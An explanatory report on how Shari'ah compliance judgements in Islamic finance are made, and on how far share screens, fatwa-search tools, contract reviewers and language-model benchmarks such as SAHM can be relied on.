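# AI Judgements of Shari'ah Compliance and How Far to Rely on Them in Financial Decisions

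## What is a Shari'ah compliance judgement, and who makes it?

Islamic finance is banking, investment and insurance that follows Islamic law, the Shari'ah. Islamic banks earn their profit by buying and reselling goods, leasing property and taking shares in business ventures, and they do not lend at interest. *SAHM* (Elbadry, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a test of how language models handle Arabic finance, puts the industry's size at four to five trillion dollars.

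A Shari'ah compliance judgement is a finding that Islamic law does or does not permit a product, contract, security or business activity, according to a named standard or a named board of scholars. Every product in Islamic finance depends on someone having judged it lawful. Qualified scholars disagree about a good deal, so "compliant" is an incomplete claim until one knows whose standard it refers to.

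Software now produces some of these judgements, or first drafts of them. Programs screen company shares, search archives of fatwas (scholars' answers to questions of Islamic law) and check contracts, and people also ask general chatbots directly. How far to rely on the answers depends partly on the kind of decision the software replaces.

### The prohibitions and the contracts

Most of the differences between Shari'ah-compliant and conventional finance come from three prohibitions. Riba is interest, or more broadly unlawful gain. A lender who lends 1,000 on condition of getting 1,100 back has taken riba. Gharar is excessive uncertainty in a contract, and the standard example is the sale of fish still in the sea. Maysir is gambling, as when two people stake money on a coin toss and one gains only because the other loses. *A Shariah Analysis on Artificial Intelligence* (Zulkepli, Muneem and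 colleagues, 2026) defines the three terms in much the same way. Every sale involves some uncertainty, so somebody has to judge how much is excessive and counts as gharar.

Murabaha is a sale at cost plus a profit that the seller discloses. The profit may be a percentage or a lump sum, according to the Accounting and Auditing Organization for Islamic Financial Institutions (AAOIFI), which writes the industry's best-known standards. AAOIFI calls the sale "banking murabaha" when a customer first promises to buy the goods and the bank then acquires them for her.

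Sukuk are certificates that companies and governments issue instead of bonds. Elbadry and colleagues define them as ownership in underlying assets rather than interest-bearing debt. The holder of a sukuk on an office building, for instance, receives part of the rent.

Tawarruq is a way of raising cash through two sales. The customer buys an asset on credit, then sells it to a third party for immediate cash, as Malaysia's central bank, Bank Negara Malaysia, explains in *Tawarruq* (2015). She might owe 11,000 next year for metal that she sells today for 10,000. Shari'ah boards differ over when to allow this because it resembles a loan at ten per cent.

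### Boards, standards and national authorities

An Islamic bank normally has its own Shari'ah board, a committee of scholars whose rulings are binding or advisory. In Malaysia, where the board is usually called a Shariah committee, Bank Negara Malaysia's *Shariah Governance* (2019) requires a full Islamic bank to have at least five members on it, most of them trained in Islamic law. The committee decides by simple majority, and the minutes must record significant dissent. It is responsible for the soundness of its decisions, even if it delegates part of the work.

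The central bank's Shariah Advisory Council, a national body, sits above the committee. The committee applies the council's ruling where one exists. If there is none, or if the committee cannot reach a decision, the bank must refer the question to the council. A committee may be stricter than the council, but the bank must then document the reasons, get its directors' views and notify the central bank immediately. Section 28 of the *Islamic Financial Services Act 2013* (cited here from the Malaysian bank Bank Muamalat's copy of the statute's Shari'ah provisions) provides that, for the purposes of the Act, compliance with a council ruling counts as compliance with the Shari'ah. Some questions of religious law therefore have a legally settled answer in Malaysia, even if scholars elsewhere disagree with it.

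The United Arab Emirates also has two levels of Shari'ah supervision. Each institution's internal committee reports every year under the Central Bank of the UAE's *Guidance Note Re Annual Shari'ah Report of Internal Shari'ah Supervision Committee* (2020), which the institution must read together with the resolutions of the national Higher Shari'ah Authority.

AAOIFI publishes standards that bind banks only where a regulator adopts them. The compendium that Elbadry and colleagues used contains 52 standards over 1,264 pages. AAOIFI's *Shari’ah Standards* lists them as mandatory in Bahrain, Jordan, the Kyrgyz Republic, Mauritius, Nigeria, Qatar (including its separate financial centre), Oman, Pakistan, Sudan, Syria, the United Arab Emirates and Yemen. Malaysia is not on that list. Kuwait recommends the standards as guidelines, and Kazakhstan built national standards on them. AAOIFI warns that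 its survey is unfinished and that some of its information may be out of date.

A country that adopts AAOIFI's standards can still change them. Bahrain applies them by default but can issue regulations that override them, according to Oxford Business Group's *Comply to grow*. What appears to be the State Bank of Pakistan's version of one adopted standard has footnotes that replace the wording of particular clauses, including one on how quickly a person must claim a right of first purchase. A tool that checks a contract against AAOIFI's standards could therefore be using a text that the bank's regulator has amended.

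### One house, from design to audit

Suppose a customer of a Malaysian bank wants a house that costs 400,000 ringgit. The bank offers to buy it and resell it to her for 600,000 ringgit, payable in 240 monthly instalments of 2,500. A conventional lender might charge the same instalment.

The arrangement is a sale because the bank owns the house for a time and carries the risks of owning it. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of jurists, set out this condition in its December 1988 resolution, *Keeping a Promise and Murābaḥah to the Purchase Orderer*. The resolution permits murabaha of this kind on goods already in the seller's possession, provided that the seller bears any loss before delivery and the consequences if the buyer returns the goods for hidden defects. Bank supervisors also treat delivery as a change in the bank's risk. Under the Central Bank of Bahrain's *Murabahah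 and Non-binding MPO* (2015), the bank's exposure to the asset's price ends on delivery, and exposure to the customer's failure to pay replaces it.

The scholars' ruling comes at the design stage. The product team brings the committee draft contracts, and the committee asks whether the bank really takes ownership and who pays if the house burns down before the resale. It also checks how the process starts, because AAOIFI's *Shari’ah Standard No. (8)*, which many institutions outside Malaysia follow, allows the bank to buy the item only in response to the customer's wish and application. Bank Muamalat's *Duties and Responsibilities of the Shariah Committee* extends the committee's remit to the product manual, advertisements, sales illustrations and brochures. When the committee approves all this, it is ruling on a type of contract, before anyone has looked at a particular customer's house.

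Suppose a branch has her sign the resale contract on Monday, but the bank does not complete its own purchase until Wednesday. The bank has sold a house it did not yet own, even though every page matches the approved template.

Shari'ah review, the institution's regular check on its own operations, is meant to catch this. In Malaysia, the senior officer in charge of compliance is responsible for it. A reviewer compares the two dates and reports the problem. The committee then deliberates on the finding and affirms it if it agrees. Any remedy the bank proposes also needs the committee's endorsement. The Central Bank of Bahrain's *Shari'a Advisory/Review Services* gives review a similar scope, covering contracts, policies, products and transactions, along with measures to correct a breach and stop it from recurring.

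Shari'ah audit comes later and covers more. Internal auditors, independent of those who sold the house or reviewed the file, assess both whether the bank's business complies and whether its controls work. They would want to know why the branch's system let staff print the resale contract before the purchase was complete, and whether the reviewers had missed the same problem in other files. They send their report to the directors and the Shari'ah committee. Bank Negara Malaysia may also order an audit by an outside auditor it approves.

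### Five kinds of task

The people involved in Shari'ah compliance judgements do different kinds of work, and for software the kind of work matters more than the job title. Nearly all of this work falls into five kinds of task.

1. Calculating an amount. An investor receives a dividend of 1,000 from a company that earned 3% of its revenue from interest. If her board's method is to give away the same share of the dividend, she owes 30 to charity.
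2. Applying a numerical threshold. A screening rule, meaning a fixed test for whether a company's shares are lawful to hold, excludes companies whose interest-bearing debt exceeds 30% of their market value. A company at 31% fails.
3. Checking a document against fixed clauses. Does the murabaha contract state the cost and the profit, as the approved template does?
4. Classifying new facts under an existing standard. The "house" turns out to be a flat that the developer has only started to build. There is an AAOIFI standard on possession, and the State Bank of Pakistan includes it in its own compendium, but somebody has to decide whether the bank possesses anything yet that it could resell.
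5. Issuing a new ruling. A bank wants to offer accounts in a novel kind of digital token, and neither its board nor any standard it follows has dealt with such a thing.

Two careful clerks with the same figures and rulebook should agree on a calculation, a threshold or a clause check. If they don't, one of them has made a mistake, and a third clerk can find it. Classification leaves more room for disagreement, because two competent scholars can read the same standard and classify an unfinished flat differently. A new ruling can't be checked against an existing text, and whether it counts as a ruling depends partly on who gave it.

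The categories overlap more than the list suggests. Even a threshold test, which looks mechanical, depends on classification. Before anyone can compute the debt ratio, somebody has to decide whether the money a company owes under its own murabaha contracts counts as interest-bearing debt. In finished software, that decision may be hidden in a data field.

### When a judgement is wrong

Bank Negara Malaysia defines "Shariah non-compliance risk" as the risk of legal sanctions, financial loss or other damage, such as a lost reputation, that an institution faces if it fails to comply with the council's rulings, the central bank's Shari'ah standards or the committee's decisions. Both this definition and a compliance judgement depend on what identifiable people have ruled.

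When a bank's scholars find a transaction unlawful, the first consequence is often lost income. The bank is not allowed to keep the profit and customarily gives it to charity. For the house in the example, this could be as much as 200,000 ringgit.

The contract itself may also need reopening. Bank Negara Malaysia warns in its *BNM Shariah Standards* that missing an essential condition of a Shari'ah contract may make the transaction invalid and affect the bank's soundness. If the steps of a single house sale were done in the wrong order, the bank might simply repeat the sale correctly. A flaw in the approved template is far worse, because every customer who signed it has the same defective contract.

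Section 28 of the Malaysian Act, as it stood on Bank Muamalat's website in March 2026, applies once an institution becomes aware that it is acting against the Shari'ah, its committee's advice or the council's rulings. The institution must immediately stop the activity and notify the central bank and its own committee. It then has thirty days, or longer if the central bank allows, to submit a plan for correcting the problem. Anyone who breaches these duties, or the general duty to comply at all times, faces up to eight years in prison, a fine of up to 25 million ringgit, or both.

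Individual scholars face the same maximum penalty. When the Act came into force, Carrier Management (2013) reported a Kuala Lumpur law firm's view that Malaysia had made Shari'ah advisers expressly accountable for the first time. They seem to be liable under section 29, which requires committee members to follow the central bank's standards on Shari'ah matters and makes failure to do so an offence.

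A fine under the Act is not by itself evidence of a religious breach. For example, the central bank fined Bank Islam 3.445 million ringgit, and Bernama's *BNM Imposes Penalties On BIMB, Bank Rakyat And BSN For Non-compliance* lists a technology risk policy among those at issue.

Elbadry and colleagues name regulatory violations and financial loss as the dangers of incorrect reasoning in this field. A believing customer can be harmed even if she loses no money. If she chose murabaha to avoid riba, but paid for years under a contract that was never a valid sale, she has done what she was trying to avoid. Scholars may well hold her blameless because she relied on people whose job it was to know, but a refund would not give her the riba-free purchase she wanted.

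### Words for trust and error

A false clearance is a verdict of "compliant" on something that the governing standard or board would reject. The opposite mistake, a wrong verdict of "not compliant", may lose the bank a sale and the customer a house. But the religious harm and the criminal penalties come mainly from false clearances, so a single accuracy figure that combines both mistakes doesn't show how often the more serious one occurs.

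Calibration is how closely a tool's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a tool gives a hundred verdicts at 90% confidence, it is well calibrated at that level if about ninety are correct, and badly overconfident if only sixty are. Calibration is separate from accuracy. A tool that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated but not much use for approving contracts.

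Calibrated reliance means that the person using the tool relies on it for each kind of task only as far as its measured reliability and the seriousness of a mistake justify. A one-in-a-hundred error rate might be tolerable for sorting customers' questions into folders, but it is much harder to accept for contract templates that five thousand home buyers will sign.

Over-reliance is accepting a tool's output when the output is wrong, or when nobody has shown that the tool is reliable at that task. A bank officer who clears a contract because an untested chatbot labelled it compliant has therefore over-relied on the chatbot, even if the Shari'ah board would also have approved the contract.

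## How do automated tools reach a verdict?

Share screens, fatwa-archive search tools, contract-review tools and general chatbots reach verdicts in different ways, so their errors arise at different steps. Share screening is the easiest to check because the organisations behind the main screens publish their formulas.

### Screening shares by ratio

A shareholder owns part of the company, including any interest it earns or pays. Many companies with lawful businesses have a bank loan or an interest-bearing deposit, so a strict rule against interest would exclude their shares.

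AAOIFI's *Financial Paper (Shares and Bonds)* (2021) is the text of Shari'ah Standard 21, which AAOIFI's board adopted in 2004. It starts from the strict rule and then makes an exception for companies whose main activity is lawful, provided that they pass three numerical tests:

- Interest-bearing loans do not exceed 30% of the company's market value.
- Interest-earning deposits do not exceed 30% of its market value.
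- Income from prohibited sources does not exceed 5% of its total income.

The company's founding document also must not list dealing in interest or in prohibited goods, such as pork, among its objectives. The exception benefits the investor, but a company that borrows any amount at interest is still doing something prohibited.

A screening program imports each company's accounts and share price from a data supplier. It removes companies whose main business is prohibited, such as brewers and conventional banks, and calculates the ratios for the rest. Then it compares each ratio with its limit and labels the share compliant or non-compliant.

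Index providers, which publish the lists of shares that many funds track, run screens of this kind with their own boards of scholars. The Dow Jones Islamic Market indices have had new limits since 21 September 2026. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Dow Jones Islamic Market Indices Compliance Criteria Methodology Update* (2026) requires a company's interest-bearing debt to be less than 30% of its average market value over the previous 24 months, and its cash plus interest-bearing securities to be less than 30% of the same average. The S&P Shariah indices, from the same provider, have the same two limits but use a 36-month average, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *S&P Shariah Indices Compliance Criteria Methodology Update* (2026).

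FTSE Russell's *FTSE Yasaar Global Equity Shariah Index Series* (2026) measures items such as debt and cash against total assets, an accounting figure that doesn't move with the share price. Debt must be less than 33.333% of total assets, and so must cash plus interest-bearing items. Accounts receivable (money that customers owe) plus cash must be less than 50%. Interest and other non-compliant income may not exceed 5% of revenue. MSCI (2025) has one index series that uses total assets and another, the M-Series, that uses a 36-month average of market value.

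Suppose a company has a market value of $1,000 million, total assets of $600 million and interest-bearing debt of $250 million. Its income is $300 million a year, of which $12 million is impermissible. Its market value has been steady for three years, and its cash and receivables pass every test.

| Rulebook | Debt divided by | Debt limit | Invented company |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAOIFI Standard 21 | Market value | At most 30% | 25%, passes |
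| Dow Jones Islamic Market | 24-month average market value | Under 30% | 25%, passes |
| S&P Shariah | 36-month average market value | Under 30% | 25%, passes |
| FTSE Yasaar | Total assets | Under 33.333% | 41.7%, fails |
| MSCI Islamic | Total assets | At most 33.33% (30% to enter) | 41.7%, fails |
| MSCI Islamic M-Series | 36-month average market value | At most 33.33% (30% to enter) | 25%, passes |

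The company's impermissible income is 4% of the total, which is within a 5% limit. The company is compliant under four of these rulebooks and non-compliant under two, with MSCI's rules producing both results, and none of the programs has made a mistake.

If the market value falls to $800 million, the debt becomes 31.25% of market value and the company fails AAOIFI's test, even though it has not borrowed more. This calculation uses the current value because Standard 21 doesn't mention an averaging period. An investor who follows the standard must observe the limits for as long as she holds the share and give up the investment if she can't.

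The 24-month average used by Dow Jones changes much more slowly. One month at $800 million lowers it to about $992 million and raises the ratio to 25.2%. The price would have to stay that low for twenty months before the ratio reached 30%.

Under the Dow Jones rules, a compliant share keeps its status if its ratio is no more than two percentage points over the limit, unless it exceeds the limit at three evaluations in a row. A non-compliant share whose ratio drops to just below the limit must pass three evaluations in a row before it becomes compliant. Two companies with the same 29% debt ratio can therefore have opposite labels, so a program needs each share's previous verdicts as well as its accounts to label it correctly.

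### Where the arithmetic depends on judgement

Dividing 250 by 1,000 and comparing the result with 30% is arithmetic, but deciding that the debt is 250 and the impermissible income is 12 takes judgement. A small change in that judgement can change the verdict. The invented company has $12 million of impermissible income, and its 5% limit is $15 million. If a reviewer moves just over $3 million of revenue, about 1% of the total, from the permitted to the prohibited column, the company fails.

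Reviewers often have to use judgement. MSCI's list of prohibited activities includes online dating services but not matrimonial services, so a reviewer has to decide which category an app belongs to. The list also includes hotels, except for companies that run them in predominantly Islamic countries and offer Shari'ah-compliant activities. The previous year's edition, MSCI (2024), excepted only hotel premises in Saudi Arabia. Zoya, a share-screening app, says scholars differ on mixed-use property, conventional insurance and advertising, and gives this as one reason its verdicts may not match another app's.

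The raw numbers may also be estimates. MSCI's data on business activities combine revenue that companies disclose with revenue that analysts extrapolate from those disclosures. When there isn't enough information to run the tests, MSCI treats the share as non-compliant, which avoids wrongly clearing it.

Tools also have to classify debt. Suppose that $75 million of the invented company's $250 million is murabaha financing from an Islamic bank. MSCI excludes Shari'ah-compliant debt from the calculation, but only for companies in certain countries, including Malaysia, Pakistan, Turkey and the Gulf states. The company would pass in Malaysia, where its debt would count as $175 million, or 29.2% of assets, but fail in Britain, where the full $250 million would count, or 41.7% of assets.

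The S&P Shariah method exempts from the ratio tests any company that operates on a fully Shari'ah-compliant basis. One sign of such a company is a Shari'ah board, but the provider reviews the list of signs case by case.

Turning a written rule into code takes judgement too, and it is easy to get wrong. *Computational Implementation of AAOIFI Standard 21 for US Public Equities* (2026) describes a screen of about 12,500 American shares. The screen limits debt and cash to 33% of market value each, but the text of Standard 21 sets the limits for debt and deposits at 30%. At its lower market value, the invented company has a ratio of 31.25%, so it would pass the screen but fail the standard it is supposed to implement. This would be a false clearance even though every calculation was correct.

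Published rules cannot always be copied directly into a program. The new Dow Jones notice has two ratio tests, but its rule for readmitting a share refers to "all three ratios", probably left over from before March 2023, when there was also a test for receivables. A programmer has to notice the discrepancy and decide how to handle it. AAOIFI's English texts are also changing. IFN Investor's *AAOIFI invites comments on English translation* reports that AAOIFI released a draft translation of Standards 1 to 61, which its board had not reviewed, and asked for comments by 30 June 2026. Anyone loading the AAOIFI standards into a program should record which text they used.

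Some scholars check the output of these screens more closely than others. For the FTSE Yasaar indices, the consultancy Yasaar filters FTSE Russell's data with its own software, and Yasaar's Shari'ah board then reviews and approves the results. MSCI's scholars approve the screening method and certify each quarter that the list of shares in the main index series matches MSCI's screening reports. They base the certificate only on that comparison, which would not reveal an analyst's mistake such as putting a dating app in the wrong category.

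### Purifying impermissible income

A share that passes may still bring its owner some prohibited income. The invented company, for example, passes the 5% test with 4% of its income prohibited. Purification means working out how much prohibited income the owner has received and giving that amount away, normally to charity.

Suppose an investor owns 10,000 shares in a company that gets 4% of its revenue from prohibited sources, and she receives a dividend of 50 cents a share, or $5,000. The formula in S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Dow Jones Islamic Market Indices Methodology* multiplies the dividend by the prohibited fraction of revenue, so she gives away 4% of $5,000, or $200. MSCI's formula gives the same answer. FTSE Russell recommends purifying dividends "at 5%", apparently as a flat rate, which would be $250.

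AAOIFI's method gives a much larger figure, $1,200. It divides the company's whole prohibited income by its total number of shares, which comes to 12 cents a share, and multiplies that by the number she owns. She owes this amount even if the company pays no dividend or makes a loss, whereas under the Dow Jones formula she has nothing to purify if there is no dividend. But AAOIFI's duty falls on whoever owns the share at the end of the financial period, so she owes nothing if she sells the day before.

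An app that tells her to "purify $200" has therefore chosen a method for her. A calculator can apply either formula correctly, but the choice between $200 and $1,200 is up to her or her scholars. Under AAOIFI's rules, a firm that acts only as an intermediary must tell the customer how the purification works so that she can do it herself.

### How often published screens disagree

Split results like the invented company's are common. Qadi, Sharma and Medda (2025), in *When Values-Based Screens Disagree*, rebuilt seven rulebooks from their published texts and applied them to the same monthly data on American shares from 1999 to 2024. This gave 939,826 cases, each one a share in a permitted industry in a given month. All seven rulebooks rejected the share in 46.3% of cases, all seven accepted it in 17.9%, and they disagreed in the other 35.9%. So all seven accepted the share in only about a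 third of the cases where at least one did.

The 35.9% disagreement rate depends on a rough estimate of impermissible income, which made many shares fail every rulebook. When Qadi and colleagues dropped the income test and compared only the balance-sheet ratios, disagreement rose to 47.3%. The pairs of rulebooks that disagreed most often, in about 25 to 27% of cases, each had one that divides by market value and one that divides by assets.

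These figures come from reconstructed lists, which the researchers made without the providers' own revenue classifications or their boards' case-by-case rulings, and without the buffers that delay a change of status. They also applied some rulebooks to years before those rulebooks existed, though disagreement was slightly higher, at 38.8%, in the period when all seven were in force. The real lists could differ from one another more or less than the reconstructed ones do, but only a very large correction would make the disagreement unimportant.

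The same study measured how often companies fail because their share price has fallen, as the invented company did. Under AAOIFI's rule, which the researchers also read as using the current market value, price movement alone could explain 65.6% of the changes from compliant to non-compliant. About half of these price-driven failures reversed within three months, compared with 11.1% of those caused by changes in a company's own debt, cash or income. Dividing by a 24-month average of market value instead cut the monthly rate of status changes on the debt test from 2.51% to 1.03%, while raising the limit from 30% to 33% made almost no difference. However, an average takes longer to reflect a lasting decline, and the researchers do not claim that it is religiously preferable.

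Verdicts also change when the rules change. The provider estimated in June 2026 that the new Dow Jones limits reduced the number of compliant shares from 7,323 to 6,360 out of 13,614. For the S&P Shariah indices, the number fell from 11,661 to 9,809 out of 21,299. Three years earlier, the same provider had relaxed its rules, and Qadi, Sharma and Medda (2026) calculated in *The Price of Permission* that this admitted 313 American companies without requiring them to do anything. Pakistan's securities regulator cut the limit on non-compliant debt from 37% to 33% of assets (SECP, 2026). It also gave people five working days to object, with evidence, to each published list, which is a useful way to catch misclassified companies.

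The label "compliant" alone omits the standard applied, the ratios and the date of the prices. A fuller label, such as "Compliant under AAOIFI Standard 21, debt 29.4%, prices of 30 September", would let a user judge how easily the verdict could change. Qadi and colleagues found that closeness to a limit helps identify shares whose status is likely to change in the following month. Zoya already shows the exact ratios for each share, and paying users can switch between methods.

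### Searching a fatwa archive

Questions such as "May I sell the car before I have finished paying for it?" involve no ratio to calculate, but a scholar has probably answered something similar. An archive tool searches for that answer. The operator divides the archive into passages, and software converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program converts the user's question in the same way and selects the passages with the closest numbers. This method, called semantic search, can match a question in everyday dialect with a fatwa in formal Arabic even if they share few words. A language model then writes a reply based on the passages. Retrieving passages and generating a reply from them is called retrieval-augmented generation.

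The search can bring back the wrong fatwa. Suppose a customer asks about buying metal on credit and selling it for cash. If she sells it to a third party, the arrangement is tawarruq, which some boards allow, but if she sells it back to the original seller, most scholars regard it as a disguised loan. The two questions have nearly identical wording, so a search by similarity may well return the ruling for the wrong one.

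The written answer can be wrong even if the search succeeds. A fatwa may permit something on two conditions, and the model's summary may mention only one. The archive may also contain fatwas that contradict each other, or include one that its author has since withdrawn. If nothing in the archive fits, the program will still find a closest passage, so the operator has to decide when the tool should stop and pass the question to a person.

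Qatar's Ministry of Endowments and Islamic Affairs runs a large service of this kind, called Fatwa Chat. Jassim Al-Ali, a director at the ministry, presented it in July at a Doha forum that IslamOnline had helped to organise (IslamOnline, 2026). According to Al-Ali, the service uses semantic search to connect users on WhatsApp and Telegram with more than 400,000 verified fatwas. He said it works with Fanar, Qatar's state-owned language model, copes with local dialects, and refers new and complex questions to muftis, scholars who issue fatwas.

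Referral is a sensible feature, but its value depends on how the service recognises a question as new. Al-Ali's account, as IslamOnline relays it, includes no figures for how often the service refers questions or how often it misses one it should have referred. He also argued that state ownership and academic partners protect Fanar's answers against invented information. Good sources probably help, but ownership doesn't stop a model from leaving out a condition.

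Al-Ali reported that 99% of users were satisfied. This doesn't measure accuracy, because people ask for a fatwa when they don't know the answer themselves. If the service answered 1,000 questions, got 100 wrong and satisfied 990 users, at least 90 people would be satisfied with a wrong answer. Satisfaction could still be 99% with 300 or 500 wrong answers. Users can judge whether a reply was quick, polite and clear. They may also prefer a reply that permits what they wanted to do, in which case wrongly permitting it would raise the score. To measure accuracy, qualified scholars would have to check a sample of the answers against the fatwas.

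In Malaysia, Bank Rakyat launched AI Fiqh Scholar with a company called Fiqh Tech. Free Malaysia Today quotes the bank's chief executive, Ahmad Shahril Mohd Shariff, as saying that the tool guarantees authentic Shari'ah sources with no fabricated information. The launch report doesn't explain how the tool works, but the promise about sources suggests that it searches a collection of texts.

The report has no test result showing whether the tool keeps its promise of no fabrication. Even a tool that did could give wrong answers, because it could cite a real fatwa about a different contract or draw the wrong conclusion from the right fatwa. In *Ethical AI in Islamic Studies*, Holm asked several chatbots whether Islamic law lets non-Muslims in a Muslim-majority country drink alcohol. ChatGPT answered yes, under certain conditions, and DeepSeek answered no. Both cited *al-Mughni*, a real book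 by the medieval jurist Ibn Qudama, but at least one of them had misrepresented the law or left out something important.

### Reviewing a contract

A contract-review tool starts by splitting the document into clauses and labelling them by topic, such as price, delivery or late payment. It then applies fixed rules to the requirements that can be checked mechanically. In the house sale described earlier, the contract should state the cost and the profit, and the instalments should add up to the total. A program can verify both with certainty if it has extracted the numbers correctly.

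A language model handles the parts of the check that depend on wording. For example, a rule might require a clause that makes the bank bear any loss before delivery. Suppose clause 7 does this, but clause 23 requires the customer to compensate the bank for "all losses connected with the property" from the day she applied. A search for the required clause would find clause 7 and report a pass. A model that compares the two clauses may detect that the second cancels the first. It may also miss the conflict, flag harmless wording, or give a different result when run again.

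Daeson Technologies, a software agency, describes a product called the Shariah AI Compliance Co-Pilot. It extracts clauses, checks them against rules the institution has approved, adds "AI-assisted contextual analysis", and produces a risk score and a structured report. It also logs activity for later audit, and the institution's scholars make the final decision. The company calls it an early-stage minimum viable product and is seeking funding and banks to pilot it, so the announcement describes a plan more than a working deployment. The announcement contains no error rates.

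Leaving the decision to scholars protects the bank only against problems that reach them. If the tool marks clause 23 as low risk and a busy reviewer reads only the high-risk clauses, nobody qualified will have read it. Unless somebody has checked the risk score's calibration, a score of 80 is useful only for ranking a file against others.

Some breaches don't appear in the contract, such as the resale that the customer signed before the bank owned the house. A fixed rule could catch that mistake by comparing two dates, but only if the bank gives the program the purchase record as well as the customer's contract. Better access to the bank's records would help more in catching this breach than a better language model.

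### Asking a general chatbot

A general chatbot is a language model trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to give replies that people find helpful. When it answers from training alone, it composes a ruling piece by piece from patterns it learned from legal manuals, news articles, forum posts and other text, without looking anything up. It produces citations the same way, so a reference can have a plausible author and title and still be wrong. Many chatbots can now also search the web or run calculations. When they do, they share the strengths and weaknesses of the archive tools and ratio screens, except that nobody has chosen the sources in advance.

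Holm's small comparison gives some idea of how much difference retrieval can make. She put three questions about Islamic law, none of them about finance, to three general chatbots and to Usul.ai, which searches libraries of Islamic texts before it answers. She marked each reply out of three. Usul.ai scored 8 out of 9, DeepSeek 6, ChatGPT 4 and Mistral's Le Chat 2. With only three questions and one marker, a repeat could easily produce a different ranking, and newer versions of these chatbots may do better. The kinds of mistake are more informative than the scores. ChatGPT correctly called a popular saying about seeking knowledge in China inauthentic but attributed it to the wrong book, and Le Chat relied on Reddit and blogs.

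A chatbot's biggest handicap in judging compliance may be that the user hasn't told it enough. Someone who asks "Are this company's shares halal?" has not named a standard, a date or a set of accounts, and the answer can depend on all three, as the invented company shows. A careful chatbot would ask which standard the user follows, because a fluent answer that assumes one without saying so may be correct under AAOIFI's standard and wrong under the one the user's fund has adopted.

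Training also stops at some date. A chatbot whose training ended in July 2026 and that doesn't search the web would have learned the Dow Jones rules of that time, which set a debt limit of 33% and had no cash test. Under the rules in force since 21 September, a company with debt at 32.5% of its average market value is excluded immediately, but the chatbot would still clear it.

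## How accurately do language models answer Islamic finance questions?

The best models in published tests correctly answer about nine in ten multiple-choice questions on Islamic finance. Smaller models, including several built for Arabic, do much worse, especially when they have to write the answer themselves. Nearly all of these tests cover rules already set out in a standard or a fatwa. There is much less evidence on whether a model can judge a whole transaction, such as the house sale with its two contract dates.

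### What SAHM asks

The most detailed results come from SAHM, the Arabic test by Elbadry and colleagues. Models write answers to 811 questions about AAOIFI's standards and to 2,000 questions that people put to scholars. They also answer the same 2,000 as multiple-choice questions with four options. The rest of SAHM covers general finance, with accounting and business exam questions and market reports to summarise or explain.

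The questions on the standards come from AAOIFI's Arabic compendium. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro converted the scanned pages to text and drafted questions and answers, and specialists in Islamic finance corrected its work. The fatwas come from 13 websites, eight of them Saudi, two Qatari, and one each from Egypt, Jordan and Syria. Gemini removed greetings and links, then wrote one correct and three wrong options for each question.

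Two Arabic speakers independently checked multiple-choice questions against the original fatwas, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.89. Kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two reviewers each approve 80 of 100 questions and give the same verdict on 90. If they had approved questions at random at the same rate, they would still have agreed on about 68. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A kappa of 0.89 is high, but it only shows that the reviewers agreed on whether a question matched its fatwa. Other scholars could still reject the fatwa.

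Of the 2,000 fatwa questions, 792 concern zakat (the annual alms that Muslims with enough wealth must pay), 407 concern riba, and only six concern sukuk. A good score is therefore more useful to someone calculating zakat than to a bank structuring a sukuk.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

Elbadry and colleagues tested 20 models, 12 of which are in the table. Another language model scored each written answer out of ten by comparing it with the reference answer.

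| Model | Multiple-choice fatwas | Written answers on AAOIFI standards | Written answers to fatwa questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91.75% | 8.04 | 8.81 |
| GPT-5 | 90.75% | 8.80 | 8.05 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.90% | 9.16 | 9.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.15% | 8.26 | 7.60 |
| GPT-4o | 87.70% | 6.66 | 6.52 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.90% | 7.00 | 6.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84.90% | 3.72 | 4.76 |
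| Qwen2.5 72B | 84.65% | 5.63 | 5.39 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80.65% | 6.17 | 5.19 |
| Fanar 1 9B | 74.45% | 4.96 | 4.46 |
| ALLaM 7B | 74.40% | 4.94 | 4.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.05% | 2.52 | 1.40 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B scored the same on multiple-choice questions, but Haiku's written answers on the standards scored almost twice as high as Llama's. A comparison based only on multiple choice would miss this difference.

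Multiple-choice questions are easier than written ones because the correct ruling, with its conditions, is among the four options. A model can find it by rejecting the other three, and random guessing would score 25%. A customer who asks a chatbot a question doesn't supply options, so scores on written answers are closer to her situation.

Elbadry and colleagues also see a gap among the top models, citing Opus's scores of 91.75% on multiple choice and 8.81 out of ten in writing. That comparison is weak because the multiple-choice score counts only fully correct answers, while the writing score averages partial credit. Gemini 3 Flash even scores slightly higher in writing than on multiple choice. The gap is much clearer among the weaker models.

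The researchers then trained three Arabic models on SAHM's own training examples, which include 9,953 fatwas. After this training, ALLaM, a Saudi model with seven billion parameters, beat GPT-5 in accounting and in the business exams (93.99% against 72.68%). But on multiple-choice fatwa questions it stayed at 74%, compared with GPT-5's 91%.

The table of written scores for the trained models seems to have the standards and fatwa columns swapped for two of the three models, ALLaM and SILMA. Their scores before training match the main results only if the headings are switched, and a separate table of re-marked answers supports this reading. With the headings corrected, training raised ALLaM's score on the standards from 4.94 to 6.48 and left its fatwa score at about 4.2. The columns for the third model, Jais, are in the right order, and its fatwa score rose from 2.51 to 4.69 with training.

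Finance may also be one of the easier parts of Islamic law for these models. The best model in *IslamicLegalBench* (2026), a broader test of Islamic law, got about 68% right. Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025) found in *Sacred or Synthetic?* that every model they tested on religious questions did worse in Arabic.

### Where the answers go wrong

For SAHM (Elbadry and colleagues), two reviewers examined a random sample of 500 wrong answers. They classed 58.5% of the errors as misunderstood concepts or wrong rulings, 11.4% as fabricated evidence, and 0.3% as mistakes in calculation. These percentages can't be simple shares of the sample, since 0.3% of 500 is one and a half answers. The paper's appendix also gives a different figure for fabricated evidence, 12.1%. The researchers may have averaged over groups of tasks. Small corrections wouldn't change the main finding that the models mostly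 got the concept or the ruling wrong.

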